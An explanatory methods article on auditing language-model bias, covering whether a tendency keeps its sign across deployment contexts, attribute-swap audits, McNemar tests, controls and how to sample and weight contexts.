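# Estimating Whether a Model's Tendency Keeps the Same Direction Across Deployment Contexts

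## What it means for a tendency to keep its sign

Large language models now help make decisions about people by ranking job applicants, sorting requests for help and advising on loans. These models can have a tendency, meaning either a systematic difference in output that comes from a feature that should not matter, such as an applicant's gender, or a systematic departure from a stated reference point, such as the correct answer. A tendency can be too small for anyone to notice in a day's work. Its total effect depends on how often people use the model and whether the tendency points the same way across the settings where they use it.

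Each of those settings is a context. Task, format, domain, language, users and surrounding instructions help define a context, so screening nurses in English and screening drivers in Dutch are two contexts even if one model does both. The context effect is the true size and sign of the tendency in one context. The auditor decides beforehand what the sign means, for example that plus means an advantage for women, and uses the same convention in every context.

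In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", language models that return a yes, a no or a choice from a list for other software to act on. Each model made 70 kinds of yes/no decision, such as whether to approve a loan, a transplant or a visa, with only the person's stated gender changed. Five of the six models gave women significantly better odds of the favourable answer than men. The gap in the average probability of a yes was at most 1.5 percentage points, and swapping a man for a woman changed between 1 and 3.5 per cent of the models' top answers. That is close to nothing for a single applicant, but TypeSafe, which makes one of the models, says "the same weights serve every account" (weights are the learned numbers that fix how a model behaves).

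### The three parts of an estimate

An auditor who measures a tendency in one context gets a number, and that number has three parts:

estimate = overall mean + context deviation + sampling noise

The overall mean is the average effect across all the contexts of interest. The context deviation is how far this particular context departs from that average. It is a fixed property of the context, so it would still be there in a second audit. Together, these two parts make up the context effect. Sampling noise is the part of the result that would change if the auditor repeated the test with fresh cases. Some of it comes from the choice of cases and some from the model. When Havinga sent TypeSafe's model the same 9,450 requests twice, the model changed its top answer on 135 of them, while the five open models gave exactly the same output both times.

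Suppose the overall mean is +1 point, the context deviation is −1.5 and the noise is +0.8. The true effect in that context is −0.5, but the auditor sees +0.3 and reports a slight lean in the usual direction.

Statisticians who pool medical trials work with the same three parts. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, treat the true effects as draws from a distribution with a mean and a standard deviation, and each trial's result as one of those true effects plus sampling error. The standard deviation, which they write as tau, is the between-context spread. When tau is small relative to the size of the mean, nearly all contexts share the mean's sign, and as tau grows, more of them have the opposite sign.

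Noise averages out over many decisions, even within one context. A context deviation persists within its context and can cancel only against the deviations of other contexts, while the overall mean does not cancel.

### How a lean of one point adds up

Suppose a model chooses between equally good candidates from two groups. It should pick each group half the time, but it picks one group 51 per cent of the time. Over 100 decisions, this changes one outcome on average. The count also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about five (√(100 × 0.5 × 0.5)), so the lean is too small to detect. Over a million decisions, the lean changes 10,000 outcomes on average and the standard deviation is only 500, so the lean is easy to detect.

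| Decisions | Average shift | Random spread | Shift ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 20 |

The shift grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the spread grows only with the square root of that number, so even a slight tendency, if it is constant, eventually produces a shift larger than the spread.

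All of this assumes that the lean keeps its direction. If it is +1 point in half of the million decisions and −1 point in the other half, the model moves 5,000 outcomes each way and the total shift is zero. A more realistic case is probably one where the decisions fall into 100 contexts of 10,000 each, and the lean is one point in every context but its sign varies at random between them. Each context then shifts by 100 in one direction or the other, and the total is typically about 1,000 away from zero. That is a tenth of the shift a constant sign would produce, but still twice the random spread. Adding more decisions within the same 100 contexts would not improve the cancellation, which depends on the number of contexts.

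### Why copies do not correct one another

People have leans too, but theirs differ and partly cancel. If a thousand loan officers each handled 1,000 applications, each with a one-point lean in a random direction, they would shift the total number of approvals by only about 300. A single model with a one-point lean would shift it by 10,000 if it handled all the applications, because its lean would be the same in every case.

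Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, works this out for any group of judges, human or machine. A judge's score contains noise, which is new on every occasion, and bias, which stays with the judge. Some of the bias is common to all judges, some belongs to those who sit together (people with the same training, or models that learned from the same data), and some is the judge's own. When k judges average their scores, the common part passes through untouched. The variance of the rest of the bias becomes

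σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

where σ² is that variance for a single judge and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two judges' biases. With ρ at zero the bracket equals 1/k, and the bias averages away as the panel grows. With ρ above zero the bracket can never drop below ρ, however many judges join.

Arbuzov's numerical example has twelve judges with a correlation of 0.9. The bracket is then 0.908, so the twelve remove about as much bias as 1.1 independent judges would. Their noise is independent and falls to 0.29 of one judge's. The panel's verdicts therefore look much steadier than a single judge's, even though they are almost as biased.

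Copies of one model are the extreme case because they share their weights. In a given context they have the same bias, so ρ is 1 and the bracket is 1 for any number of copies. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) splits the error of an average in a similar way, into squared bias, a floor that depends on the correlation, and a remaining variance. Extra samples reduce only the remaining variance.

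Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect directly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that can only be answered by estimating, and split each error into the model's overall bias, its deviation on that question and a residual. Each question corresponds to a context here. The deviation shared by all of a model's answers to a question accounted for a median of 91 per cent of the variance in error. Averaging thirty answers from the same model therefore reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, whereas answers with no bias on each question would have allowed a reduction of 74 to 79 per cent. Three rounds of debate among copies of a model brought their answers much closer together but left the shared error unchanged. These are estimation errors in fairly small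 models, and the proportions may differ for other tendencies, but the same arithmetic applies.

A mixture of different models would do only somewhat better. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, all 15 models had a positive average error, so pooling them did not shrink the bias. If their biases had been independent, pooling would have shrunk it by a factor of nearly four. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that models' errors correlate, and more strongly among accurate models and those from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of pairs of models to judge whether claims were true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors only from 0.36 to 0.26.

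Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, grant that a single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms are to all be biased against it. But they deny that sharing one algorithm is therefore more likely to shut the group out of work, since ninety different rankings can also combine to leave its members without jobs. They also point out that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all the outcomes come from one ranking. That advantage is real, but it depends on someone looking in the contexts where the effect occurs.

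### A change of size and a change of sign

Context effects may all point in the same direction and differ only in strength, which statisticians call a quantitative interaction. If some effects are truly positive and others truly negative, that is a sign reversal, or qualitative interaction.

In medicine, a drug's effect can reverse from one group of patients to another. *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (Zhao, Small and Su, 2017) cites two examples. In one trial, interferon improved survival in late-stage kidney cancer but did harm in the early stage. Tranexamic acid lowered the risk of bleeding to death when doctors gave it within three hours of an injury, but raised that risk when they gave it later. A doctor who knew only the average effect of either drug would treat some patients wrongly.

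*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that give more benevolent answers than a human baseline, and it provides an example of a tendency that changes in size but not in sign. When the prompt was in Chinese, one of the models, Qwen3-32B, showed a stronger aversion to harm and a weaker optimism about fairness, but both stayed above the baseline. Changing the language never flipped the sign for any model or dimension in the study. This result shows that such a lean accumulates over Chinese and English users, but finding out by how much still requires measuring it in both languages.

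The word "truly" in the definition of a reversal matters because noise often produces false reversals. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, distinguish a mechanism that has the same effect in different settings from one whose effects only share a sign, and note that even two studies with identical true effects can produce estimates of opposite sign. If the lean is exactly +1 point in two contexts and an auditor observes 1,000 decisions in each, the two estimates will disagree in sign nearly four times in ten. Slough and Tyson also warn that a difference in sign is informative about the settings only if both studies make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way.

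### Three claims that sound alike

"The tendency keeps its sign" can mean at least three things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

The average claim is that the deployment-weighted effect is not zero. This effect is the average of the context effects, weighted by each context's share of real use. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) defines a similar quantity, the target population average treatment effect, which is the effect in the population and setting that a researcher wants to draw conclusions about. The majority claim is that the effect has the same sign in most contexts. The auditor has to choose whether "most" is measured by number of contexts or by share of use. The every-context claim is that no context has an effect with the opposite sign.

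An invented example with three contexts shows how they differ. The effect is the advantage, in percentage points, that a model gives women.

| Context | Share of use | Context effect | Outcomes shifted per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applications | 60% | +2 | +12,000 |
| Loan applications | 30% | +1 | +3,000 |
| Rental applications | 10% | −3 | −3,000 |
| All uses | 100% | +1.2 | +12,000 |

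The deployment-weighted effect is +1.2 points, so the average claim is true. The majority claim is also true on either reading. The every-context claim is false because women who apply for a flat are three points worse off.

If the model stays the same but its use shifts to 60 per cent rentals and 20 per cent each for the other two contexts, the deployment-weighted effect becomes −1.2. The model still favours women in two of the three contexts, but on average it now disfavours them. The average claim therefore depends partly on who uses the model, and it can change even when the model's weights do not. Of the three claims, only the every-context claim holds under any mix of uses, because if all the effects are positive, every weighted average of them is positive too.

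All 15 models that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested on estimation questions overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at around two million. Ten of the models still had an average error across all the questions that was distinguishable from zero. A report that these ten models "overestimate" would be correct about the average but wrong about large quantities.

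A precise average can hide differences in direction. Higgins and colleagues compared eight real trials that had consistent results with 80 invented trials whose results varied widely in size and direction. Both sets had the same estimated mean and standard error. They therefore consider testing whether the average differs from zero often less important than asking whether the effects share a direction, or what the effect would be in a new study.

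For the majority claim, Egami and Hartman let a researcher test whether an effect is positive in at least, say, 80 per cent of the variations studied, since a test that requires all of them to be positive can fail because of one inconclusive result. *Analytic methodology for childhood predictor analyses* describes how the Global Flourishing Study, a survey across many countries, estimates the proportion of countries with an effect above a set threshold and the proportion with one below the matching negative threshold, because both can be sizeable at once. Each of the three claims needs its own formal test, and a forecast for an unexamined context needs a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the effect there.

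Which claim matters depends on whose interests are at stake. A regulator who wants to know how many outcomes a model shifts across a whole country needs the deployment-weighted effect, which a reversal in a small context hardly changes. A woman looking for a flat doesn't benefit from an opposite effect on job applications. She needs to know the effect in her own context, and she can infer its direction without a separate measurement only if the every-context claim holds.

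American employment guidelines support her view, in that they judge discrimination job by job. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined some four million applications that the vendor pymetrics had scored for 156 employers, using applicants' performance in online games. Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the 0.8 below which American regulators may start to ask questions. But 10.62 per cent of jobs, when assessed individually, showed an adverse impact on Black applicants, and these jobs received about a quarter of all the applications that Black applicants sent. The pooled ratio was also unfavourable to Black applicants, so it concealed the size of the disparity in these jobs rather than its direction. If some other positions had strongly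 favoured Black applicants, the pooled ratio could have been exactly 1 with the same harm in these jobs.

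## Measuring the signed effect in one context with attribute swaps

An auditor must measure a tendency, including its sign, in each context before adding it up across contexts. Auditors usually do this with an attribute swap. They run the same input twice, changing only one feature, such as an applicant's name, and compare the outputs.

Correspondence audits used attribute swaps before language models existed. In these audits, researchers send out fictitious applications that differ only in a detail suggesting the applicant's race or gender. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues note in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that social scientists and government agencies have studied hiring, housing and other decisions this way for at least fifty years. In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and employers called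 back applicants with white-sounding names about 50 per cent more often than those with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied a later version of that design to fourteen language models.

If a model handles each request separately, an auditor can submit the same résumé under two names and hold everything else exactly constant. The first request can't affect the model's response to the second, whereas an employer who receives both résumés may notice that they are the same.

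### Fixing the direction before the test

Gao and colleagues subtract the callback rate for Black-sounding names from the rate for white-sounding names, so a positive difference means an advantage for white applicants. A sign convention also has to work when swaps run in both directions. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines models that answer surveys in place of people, and changes one field of each respondent's profile. Some swaps change "man" to "woman" and others do the reverse, so the study signs each difference by the direction of its swap, with plus always meaning a move towards "woman". Without this step, the differences from opposite swaps would cancel out and hide a real effect.

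The sign of the effect can also depend on whether the reference point is equal treatment, where the gap is zero, or a human baseline. A field experiment at 108 large American firms, which Gao and colleagues use for comparison, found that employers favoured white-sounding names by 1.6 percentage points. A model with a gap of +1.0 would favour white applicants compared with equal treatment, but Black applicants compared with those employers. An audit therefore has to state which reference it uses.

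Sometimes there is no agreed reference. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured models' preferences on six workplace topics. They use the term "bias" only for gender and age, where equal-employment law supplies a standard, and call a leaning towards remote work or a four-day week a "systematic preference".

Finally, the auditor decides how small an effect still matters. One point might be a sensible threshold for a widely used model, where small leans add up. Guey and colleagues had 720 answers per model on each topic and expected even negligible effects to be statistically significant, so they relied on effect size instead. Effect size also depends on the unit. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that dividing the average shift by the spread of the shifts gives a large number whenever a model moves every respondent by the same tiny amount.

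A threshold also helps to interpret a result that isn't significant. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five models rank applicants for jobs, loans and medical triage. They looked for a penalty at least as large as the 0.067 rank positions reported in an earlier benchmark. In hiring, they could rule out any penalty above 0.052 positions, including one of the published size. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so they could have missed a penalty of the published size.

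### Keeping the sign through the arithmetic

Some audits ask a model how far it agrees with a claim. Guey and colleagues asked ten models about the claim "Male managers tend to be more effective than female managers", and about its mirror image with the two groups exchanged. They scored answers from +2 (strongly agree) to −2 (strongly disagree). Agreement with the mirrored claim points the other way, so they reversed the sign of those scores before averaging:

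aligned score = score, for the original wording

aligned score = −score, for the reversed wording

Suppose a model disagrees with any comparison between men and women and scores −1 on both wordings. A plain average of −1 would look like a preference for female managers. Flipping the sign of the score on the swapped wording gives −1 and +1, which average to zero. This is correct because the model favors neither.

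It is easy to lose track of whether a score has been re-signed. For GPT-5.2, Guey and colleagues report −2.00 on the original wording, +0.98 on the reversed wording and −0.51 overall. They read the +0.98 as agreement that women are the better managers. But −0.51 is the plain average of the other two figures, so the +0.98 must already be re-signed, which means that GPT-5.2 also rejected the claim about women, though less firmly than the claim about men. If it had agreed that women are better, the overall score would have been about −1.5. The overall score has the same direction on either reading, but a model that declines to rank the sexes is likely to behave differently in use from one that ranks women higher. An audit should therefore report the score for each wording as well as the average. It should also report how often the model declined to answer, since a score near zero can come from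 balanced answers or from no answers.

Other audits deliberately discard the sign by counting every change as positive. If each swapped pair has an effect of +1, −1 or 0, the effects add up to b − c, where b is the number of +1 effects and c is the number of −1 effects. *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations* (2025) explains that their absolute values add up to b + c, the total number of changes. Dividing that total by the number of pairs gives the "flip rate" that many audits publish.

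A flip rate cannot show direction, and it is also a poor detector of small effects. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, sent medical cases to a model repeatedly without changing anything, and its action differed between 8.7 per cent of pairs of runs. They then showed that for a yes/no action in a given case

expected flip rate = run-to-run disagreement + δ²

where δ is the change that the swap makes to the probability of a yes, and the disagreement is the average for the two versions. A shift of ten points (δ = 0.1) therefore adds only one point to the flip rate. The signed difference captures all ten.

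Bellibatlu and colleagues also simulated audits of 300 cases. In one scenario, the swap raised the probability of a yes by ten points in every case. In another, the swap raised the probability in half the cases and lowered it in the rest. The flip rates were almost the same, 12.2 and 11.7 per cent. A signed test detected the uniform shift in 94 per cent of the simulated audits and flagged the opposing shifts in 5 per cent, about its false-alarm rate. This is the right behaviour for measuring the average effect in a context, since the opposing shifts cancel, but it means that a signed result near zero doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature.

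Absolute values are also positive even when the model has no lean. Four changes that fall at random will often split three to one, giving an absolute imbalance of 0.5. An auditor who uses absolute values has to subtract the imbalance that chance alone would produce.

Setting negative values to zero has similar consequences. *Safety Alignment Illusion* (Bhatnagar, 2026) scored open models by how much more natural they found a stereotype than its opposite, and replaced negative scores with zero before averaging so that preferences for the opposite would not cancel preferences for the stereotype. That is a fair choice for measuring how much stereotyping occurs, but it removes the information about direction. The paper prints a sample of seven raw scores from open models: −2.875, −2.972, 3.019, −0.694, 0.585, 0.082 and 0.548. Their average is −0.33, a lean against the stereotypes. With the negative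 scores set to zero, the average is +0.60, which the paper's scale classes as mild bias. Seven scores are too few to conclude much about the models, but an average calculated this way can never be negative, so it could not reveal a reversal with any amount of data.

### Running the swap

Gao and colleagues' audit shows the basic procedure. They took about 6,000 real job postings and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in their names. Each model received one candidate at a time and output yes or no to a first interview.

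The auditor has to keep the model version and settings the same for both halves of a pair. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) also kept each model on the same provider's server where they could, because a change in how the provider runs the model could look like a bias.

If the model compares two candidates side by side, their order needs balancing too. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) asked 22 models to choose between two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. He showed every pair twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5 per cent of the time, but this did not affect the gender comparison because each gender came first equally often. If women had always come first, the bias towards the first candidate would have looked like a preference for women.

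Even the labels given to candidates can bias the measurement. Rozado hid the names and called every man "Candidate A" and every woman "Candidate B". The models picked A 52.3 per cent of the time, which looked like a lean towards men even though the models couldn't see anyone's gender. When he alternated the labels, the difference disappeared.

The last part of the design is to count independent documents correctly. Gaebler and colleagues made 6,408 synthetic applications from 801 real applications for teaching posts, with eight versions of each to cover every combination of four races and two genders. The eight versions share the original's strengths and weaknesses, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers therefore clustered their errors by original application, treating each family of versions as one unit when estimating uncertainty. Gao and colleagues did the equivalent by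 repeatedly resampling whole job postings. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model they tested, this gave a 95 per cent interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points, almost the same as treating the pairs as independent. Clustering tends to matter more when an auditor makes many pairs from few documents.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model favours women when it screens loan applications. She sends 576 applications, each in a woman's version and a man's version, and gets these results:

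| | Man's version approved | Man's version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version approved | 275 | 25 |
| Woman's version refused | 8 | 268 |

In 543 pairs the decision is the same for both versions. The other 33 are discordant pairs, in which the two decisions differ. The model approves only the woman in 25 of them (b) and only the man in 8 (c). With n as the number of pairs,

gap = (b − c)/n = 17/576 = +2.95 percentage points

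standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = √32.5/576 = 0.99 points

The 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.0 to 4.9 points. If the auditor had set her threshold at one point, the lower end of the interval would be barely above it. With 576 women and 576 unrelated men instead of pairs, the standard error would have been about 2.9 points, and the same gap would have been indistinguishable from chance.

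Could the split of 25 to 8 be luck? If the model had no lean, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test works out how often 33 tosses would come out at least as unevenly as 25 to 8. The answer is about 5 times in 1,000 (p = 0.005). Gao and colleagues use a common approximation to the same test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c) = 16²/33 = 7.8

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5 per cent level. The test does not use the 543 pairs that agree. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a smaller example in which a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one among 20 problems. The gain is 7/20, or 35 percentage points, but the test uses only the nine problems on which the methods differ.

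Martorell and colleagues use a third quantity, the direction of disagreement:

(b − c)/(b + c) = 17/33 = +0.52

It runs from −1 to +1, and zero means that changes go both ways equally often. It measures how one-sided the changes are, regardless of how many there are. Two other invented audits of 576 pairs show why the three quantities are not interchangeable:

| Changes favouring women / men | Gap (points) | Standard error | Direction of disagreement | McNemar's p |
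|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 8 | +2.95 | 0.99 | +0.52 | 0.005 |
| 217 / 200 | +2.95 | 3.54 | +0.04 | 0.43 |
| 3 / 1 | +0.35 | 0.35 | +0.50 | 0.63 |

In the second audit, the gap is the same as in the first, but the model is so erratic that the gap could easily be noise. In the third, the changes are about as one-sided as in the first, but there are only four of them. To work out how many outcomes a model shifts, or to combine contexts, the auditor needs the gap and its standard error. The direction of disagreement cannot replace the gap for either purpose, because the ratio can be 0.5 whether there are four changes or four thousand.

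The number of discordant pairs limits what the test can detect. Five discordant pairs that all go in the same direction give p = 0.06, so an audit needs at least six to reach the 5 per cent level. In the simulation by Bellibatlu and colleagues, a uniform shift of ten points was significant in 0.4 per cent of audits with 16 cases and 44 per cent of audits with 100.

### Controls

A significant gap shows that something about the swap moves the model in one direction, but the cause may not be the feature the auditor meant to test. Controls help determine whether it is.

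One kind of control is a swap between two neutral values. Martorell and colleagues studied whether models refuse requests to gain or take away power more often depending on the nationalities of the people involved. Besides swapping the United States and China, they swapped pairs of countries equally close to both powers, assigned so that neither side of the comparison had any particular meaning. A sound method should find no lean in these neutral swaps, and theirs found none beyond chance. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, changes a patient's name from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah" while keeping her race and gender the same. If this changes the triage decision as much as changing her gender does, the gender result is hard to interpret.

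Another kind of control changes an irrelevant detail. Vohra and Ravikiran varied an applicant's hobby or neighbourhood. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) replaced random words with others of the same length, 20 times for each case. *Compared to What?* (2026) used paraphrases that kept the meaning. It found that across 919 medical questions, paraphrasing changed the model's answer almost exactly as often as changing the patient's gender did. The flip rate for gender alone would therefore have suggested that the model was sensitive to gender, when it may only have been sensitive to wording.

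Random edits like these matter less for a signed gap, since they should not favour one group and mostly add noise. A consistent difference in wording is a bigger problem. The words for one group may be rarer, and the model may react to that rarity. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore include an invented nationality among their controls, along with an irrelevant personal detail and an exact repeat of the input. They count a disparity as credible only to the extent that it exceeds the largest of the three control effects.

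These controls protect against false findings. A planted disparity, an artificial effect of known size that the analysis ought to recover, protects against missing a real one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

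The estimates rise with the planted effect sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero, so the method could not have established even the sign of effects that small. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the effects in dispute were about that size. A planted effect is most useful when it is the smallest size the auditor has decided matters.

If a model cannot tell which group a name suggests, a gap of zero is no evidence of equal treatment, so the model's ability to recognise the feature is also worth checking. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state the race and gender of each synthetic applicant, and in most cases the answers matched the intended ones more than 90 per cent of the time.

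### What goes wrong

A name that suggests race may also suggest social class, and Vohra and Ravikiran concede that their design cannot separate the two. Using many names guards against the quirks of any one of them. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 pairs of first names and surnames and repeated the analysis leaving out one pair at a time, which never moved a main result by more than 0.02 standard deviations. Using many names doesn't help, though, if the names for one group all suggest a lower class. An explicit statement of gender or race avoids the problem, but real applications may not contain one, and the model may react to it differently than to a name.

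Changing one cue can also leave others that contradict it. One test in *EQUITRIAGE* changes the gender but keeps the name, turning "Keisha, 59-year-old female" into "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The model's response to such a patient may reflect the mismatch rather than the gender. Gaebler and colleagues changed titles and pronouns along with the names, listed one of three similar universities for every applicant, and removed mentions of a husband or wife.

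A swap can also change two things at once. When Martorell and colleagues exchanged the United States and China, the user's country and the affected party's country both changed, so they had to estimate the two effects separately. On requests that shifted no power, models refused more often when either the user or the affected party came from China or one of its allies, so the two effects cancelled out in the swap.

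Inputs may differ even when the auditor believes they are identical. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side experiments, a fault in the schedule paired Black-sounding names with weaker applications, with an average rating of 2.96 against 3.39 in the original test. This produced an apparent penalty of 0.32 points, which shrank to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

If every applicant is so strong that the model approves all of them, no swap can change a decision, so there are no discordant pairs to count and the auditor learns nothing about borderline applicants. If the model outputs its probability of a yes, she can compare those probabilities, which may differ even when the decisions don't. Otherwise she needs harder cases. Martorell and colleagues wrote control requests that a cautious assistant might or might not refuse, because a request that every model accepts cannot reveal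 a bias.

Ties in rankings cause the same problem. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under names suggesting different races and allowed equal ranks. The models ranked all four equally every time, as they also did when the copies differed only in a hobby. In both cases, the models usually described the task as a fairness test when asked. Vohra and Ravikiran don't count these ties as estimates of the effect, which seems right, since real applicants seldom submit identical documents. They took their ranking results from groups of applications that differed in quality, rotating the names so that every race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position.

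Even a perfect swap tests only the cue it changes. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious cues from their applications, and models could still infer race and gender from what remained. A model that ignored names but penalised people for the remaining cues would pass a name-swap audit.

### Differences, odds ratios and ratings

For a yes/no outcome, an auditor can express the gap as a difference in percentage points or as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In the worked example, the model approved 300 of the women's versions and 283 of the men's, so the odds are 300/276 and 283/293, and their ratio is 1.13. Dividing the discordant counts, 25/8, gives an odds ratio of 3.1, which describes the pairs rather than the groups. Both ratios are above 1 whenever the percentage-point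 difference is above zero, so the choice of measure does not change the sign within one context.

Researchers use ratios because a difference can hide the starting rate. Rises from 1 to 3 per cent and from 50 to 52 per cent are both two percentage points, but the first triples the rate. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), which measures how often models abandon an answer when someone disagrees, reports ratios alongside differences for this reason. Martorell and colleagues use odds ratios because refusal rates differ widely between their types of request.

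Once the auditor averages over contexts, the two scales can disagree. Suppose that two contexts get equal use:

| Context | Men approved | Women approved | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 46% | −4 points | 0.85 |
| B | 2% | 4% | +2 points | 2.04 |
| Average | | | −1 point | 1.32 |

The average odds ratio here is found by averaging the logarithms of the odds ratios and converting back, so that 2 and 0.5 cancel. By this measure the model favours women overall, but by the average difference it disfavours them. Both calculations are correct. Over a million uses, women lose 20,000 approvals in context A and gain 10,000 in context B, so an auditor who wants the total effect on outcomes should average the differences.

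Ratings are harder to use, because the sign of the effect can depend on the scale even within one context. Suppose a model gives every man's version a 3 out of 5, and gives half of the women's versions a 2 and the other half a 5. Women average 3.5 and men 3.0. But the step from 3 to 5 may be worth less than twice the step from 2 to 3. If a 5 counts as 3.5, women average 2.75 and the sign flips, although the order of the ratings is unchanged.

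The choice of cut-off can also reverse the direction of the effect. An employer who interviews everyone rated at least 3 interviews all the men and half the women, while one who interviews only those rated 5 interviews half the women and no men. Gaebler and colleagues found a similar pattern in the ratings of the real, unswapped applications: Black and Hispanic applicants received the top rating more often than white applicants, but white applicants more often received at least a 4, though the estimates were imprecise.

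Rescaling the ratings can change the sign of the gap unless one group does at least as well at every cut-off. The auditor can avoid assumptions about the distance between ratings by counting the pairs in which the woman's version gets the higher rating and those in which the man's does, but in the example above the two counts are equal. When a rating is used to make a decision, the auditor should apply the employer's or lender's actual cut-off and measure the gap in that decision.

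## Choosing contexts, and how a poor choice makes a lean look like noise

An attribute swap gives the sign of a tendency in one context. An auditor can rarely test every context, so her claim about a whole deployment also depends on which ones she chooses. A careless choice can bring the average close to zero even if the model leans the same way in most of its work. Each test may be flawless, so she won't find the problem by checking the results separately.

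### Listing the contexts and weighting them by use

A sampling frame is survey researchers' term for the list from which they draw a sample. For a language model, the best frame is a log of real requests, grouped into contexts. An auditor without access to the logs may have to build a frame from customer lists, product pages or a survey of users. Contexts missing from the frame can't enter the sample, so she should write down what it leaves out, such as customers whose contracts forbid logging.

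She then divides the frame into strata, groups of contexts that share a property she chose in advance. Strata are most useful when the sign might plausibly differ between them. She draws contexts at random within each stratum and measures the effect in each context. To get the deployment-weighted effect, she multiplies each stratum's average effect by that stratum's share of use and adds the results.

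Here is an invented example, with effects in percentage points in favour of women:

| Stratum | Contexts in the frame | Share of use | Contexts tested | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, in English | 120 | 50% | 20 | +1.6 |
| Hiring, other languages | 300 | 15% | 20 | +0.4 |
| Lending | 60 | 25% | 20 | +1.2 |
| Housing | 20 | 10% | 20 | −2.0 |

The effect is +0.96 points when contexts are weighted by use. It is +0.69 when every context in the frame counts equally, because the many small contexts in other languages lower the average, and only +0.30 when the four strata count equally. All three figures come from the same measurements, but only the first predicts how many outcomes the model shifts.

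Within a stratum, the auditor can take a plain average if she draws each context with a probability proportional to its traffic. If every context has the same chance of selection, she has to weight the results by traffic. Very large contexts should always be in the sample and get more of the test pairs. Suppose that one customer accounts for half of all use and fifty others for 1 per cent each. With equal numbers of pairs in all 51 contexts, the weighted average is only about as precise as an average over four contexts of equal size.

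Some customers will refuse to take part. *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022), which concerns trials run at many sites, explains that a hand-picked sample gives a biased average when a site's chance of inclusion is correlated with the effect there. This could easily happen in an audit, because a company that has already checked its hiring prompts for bias has less reason to refuse. The paper recommends replacing a site that declines with another from the same stratum. That reduces the bias but can't remove it if the companies that refuse differ from those in the same stratum that agree.

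### Random draws and deliberate variation

An auditor can also choose contexts because they differ, which methodologists call purposive variation. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for experimental social scientists, lists four things that may vary: people, treatments, outcomes and settings. In a hiring audit, the people might be junior and senior applicants, and the treatment might be a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement of gender. The outcome might be a decision or a rating, and the settings might differ in language and in the employer's instructions.

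If the effect is positive in all these contexts, the auditor has good evidence that it will be positive elsewhere, provided the effect in the new context lies between the smallest and the largest she has measured. Her data can't confirm this condition, but she can make it more plausible by including the contexts where she most expects the lean to vanish or reverse.

Deliberate variation doesn't produce a meaningful average, though. In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) combined 12 countries, five different years from 1990 to 2030, three styles of speech and two kinds of observer into 360 contexts. In each, a model had to say which of three options most people would consider typical: a stereotype, its opposite or something unrelated. The year 1990 appears as often as each of the other years, although few real requests are set in 1990. An average over all 360 contexts is therefore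 a poor guide to everyday use, and Basu and Chakraborty present their benchmark as a stress test rather than a measure of true bias rates.

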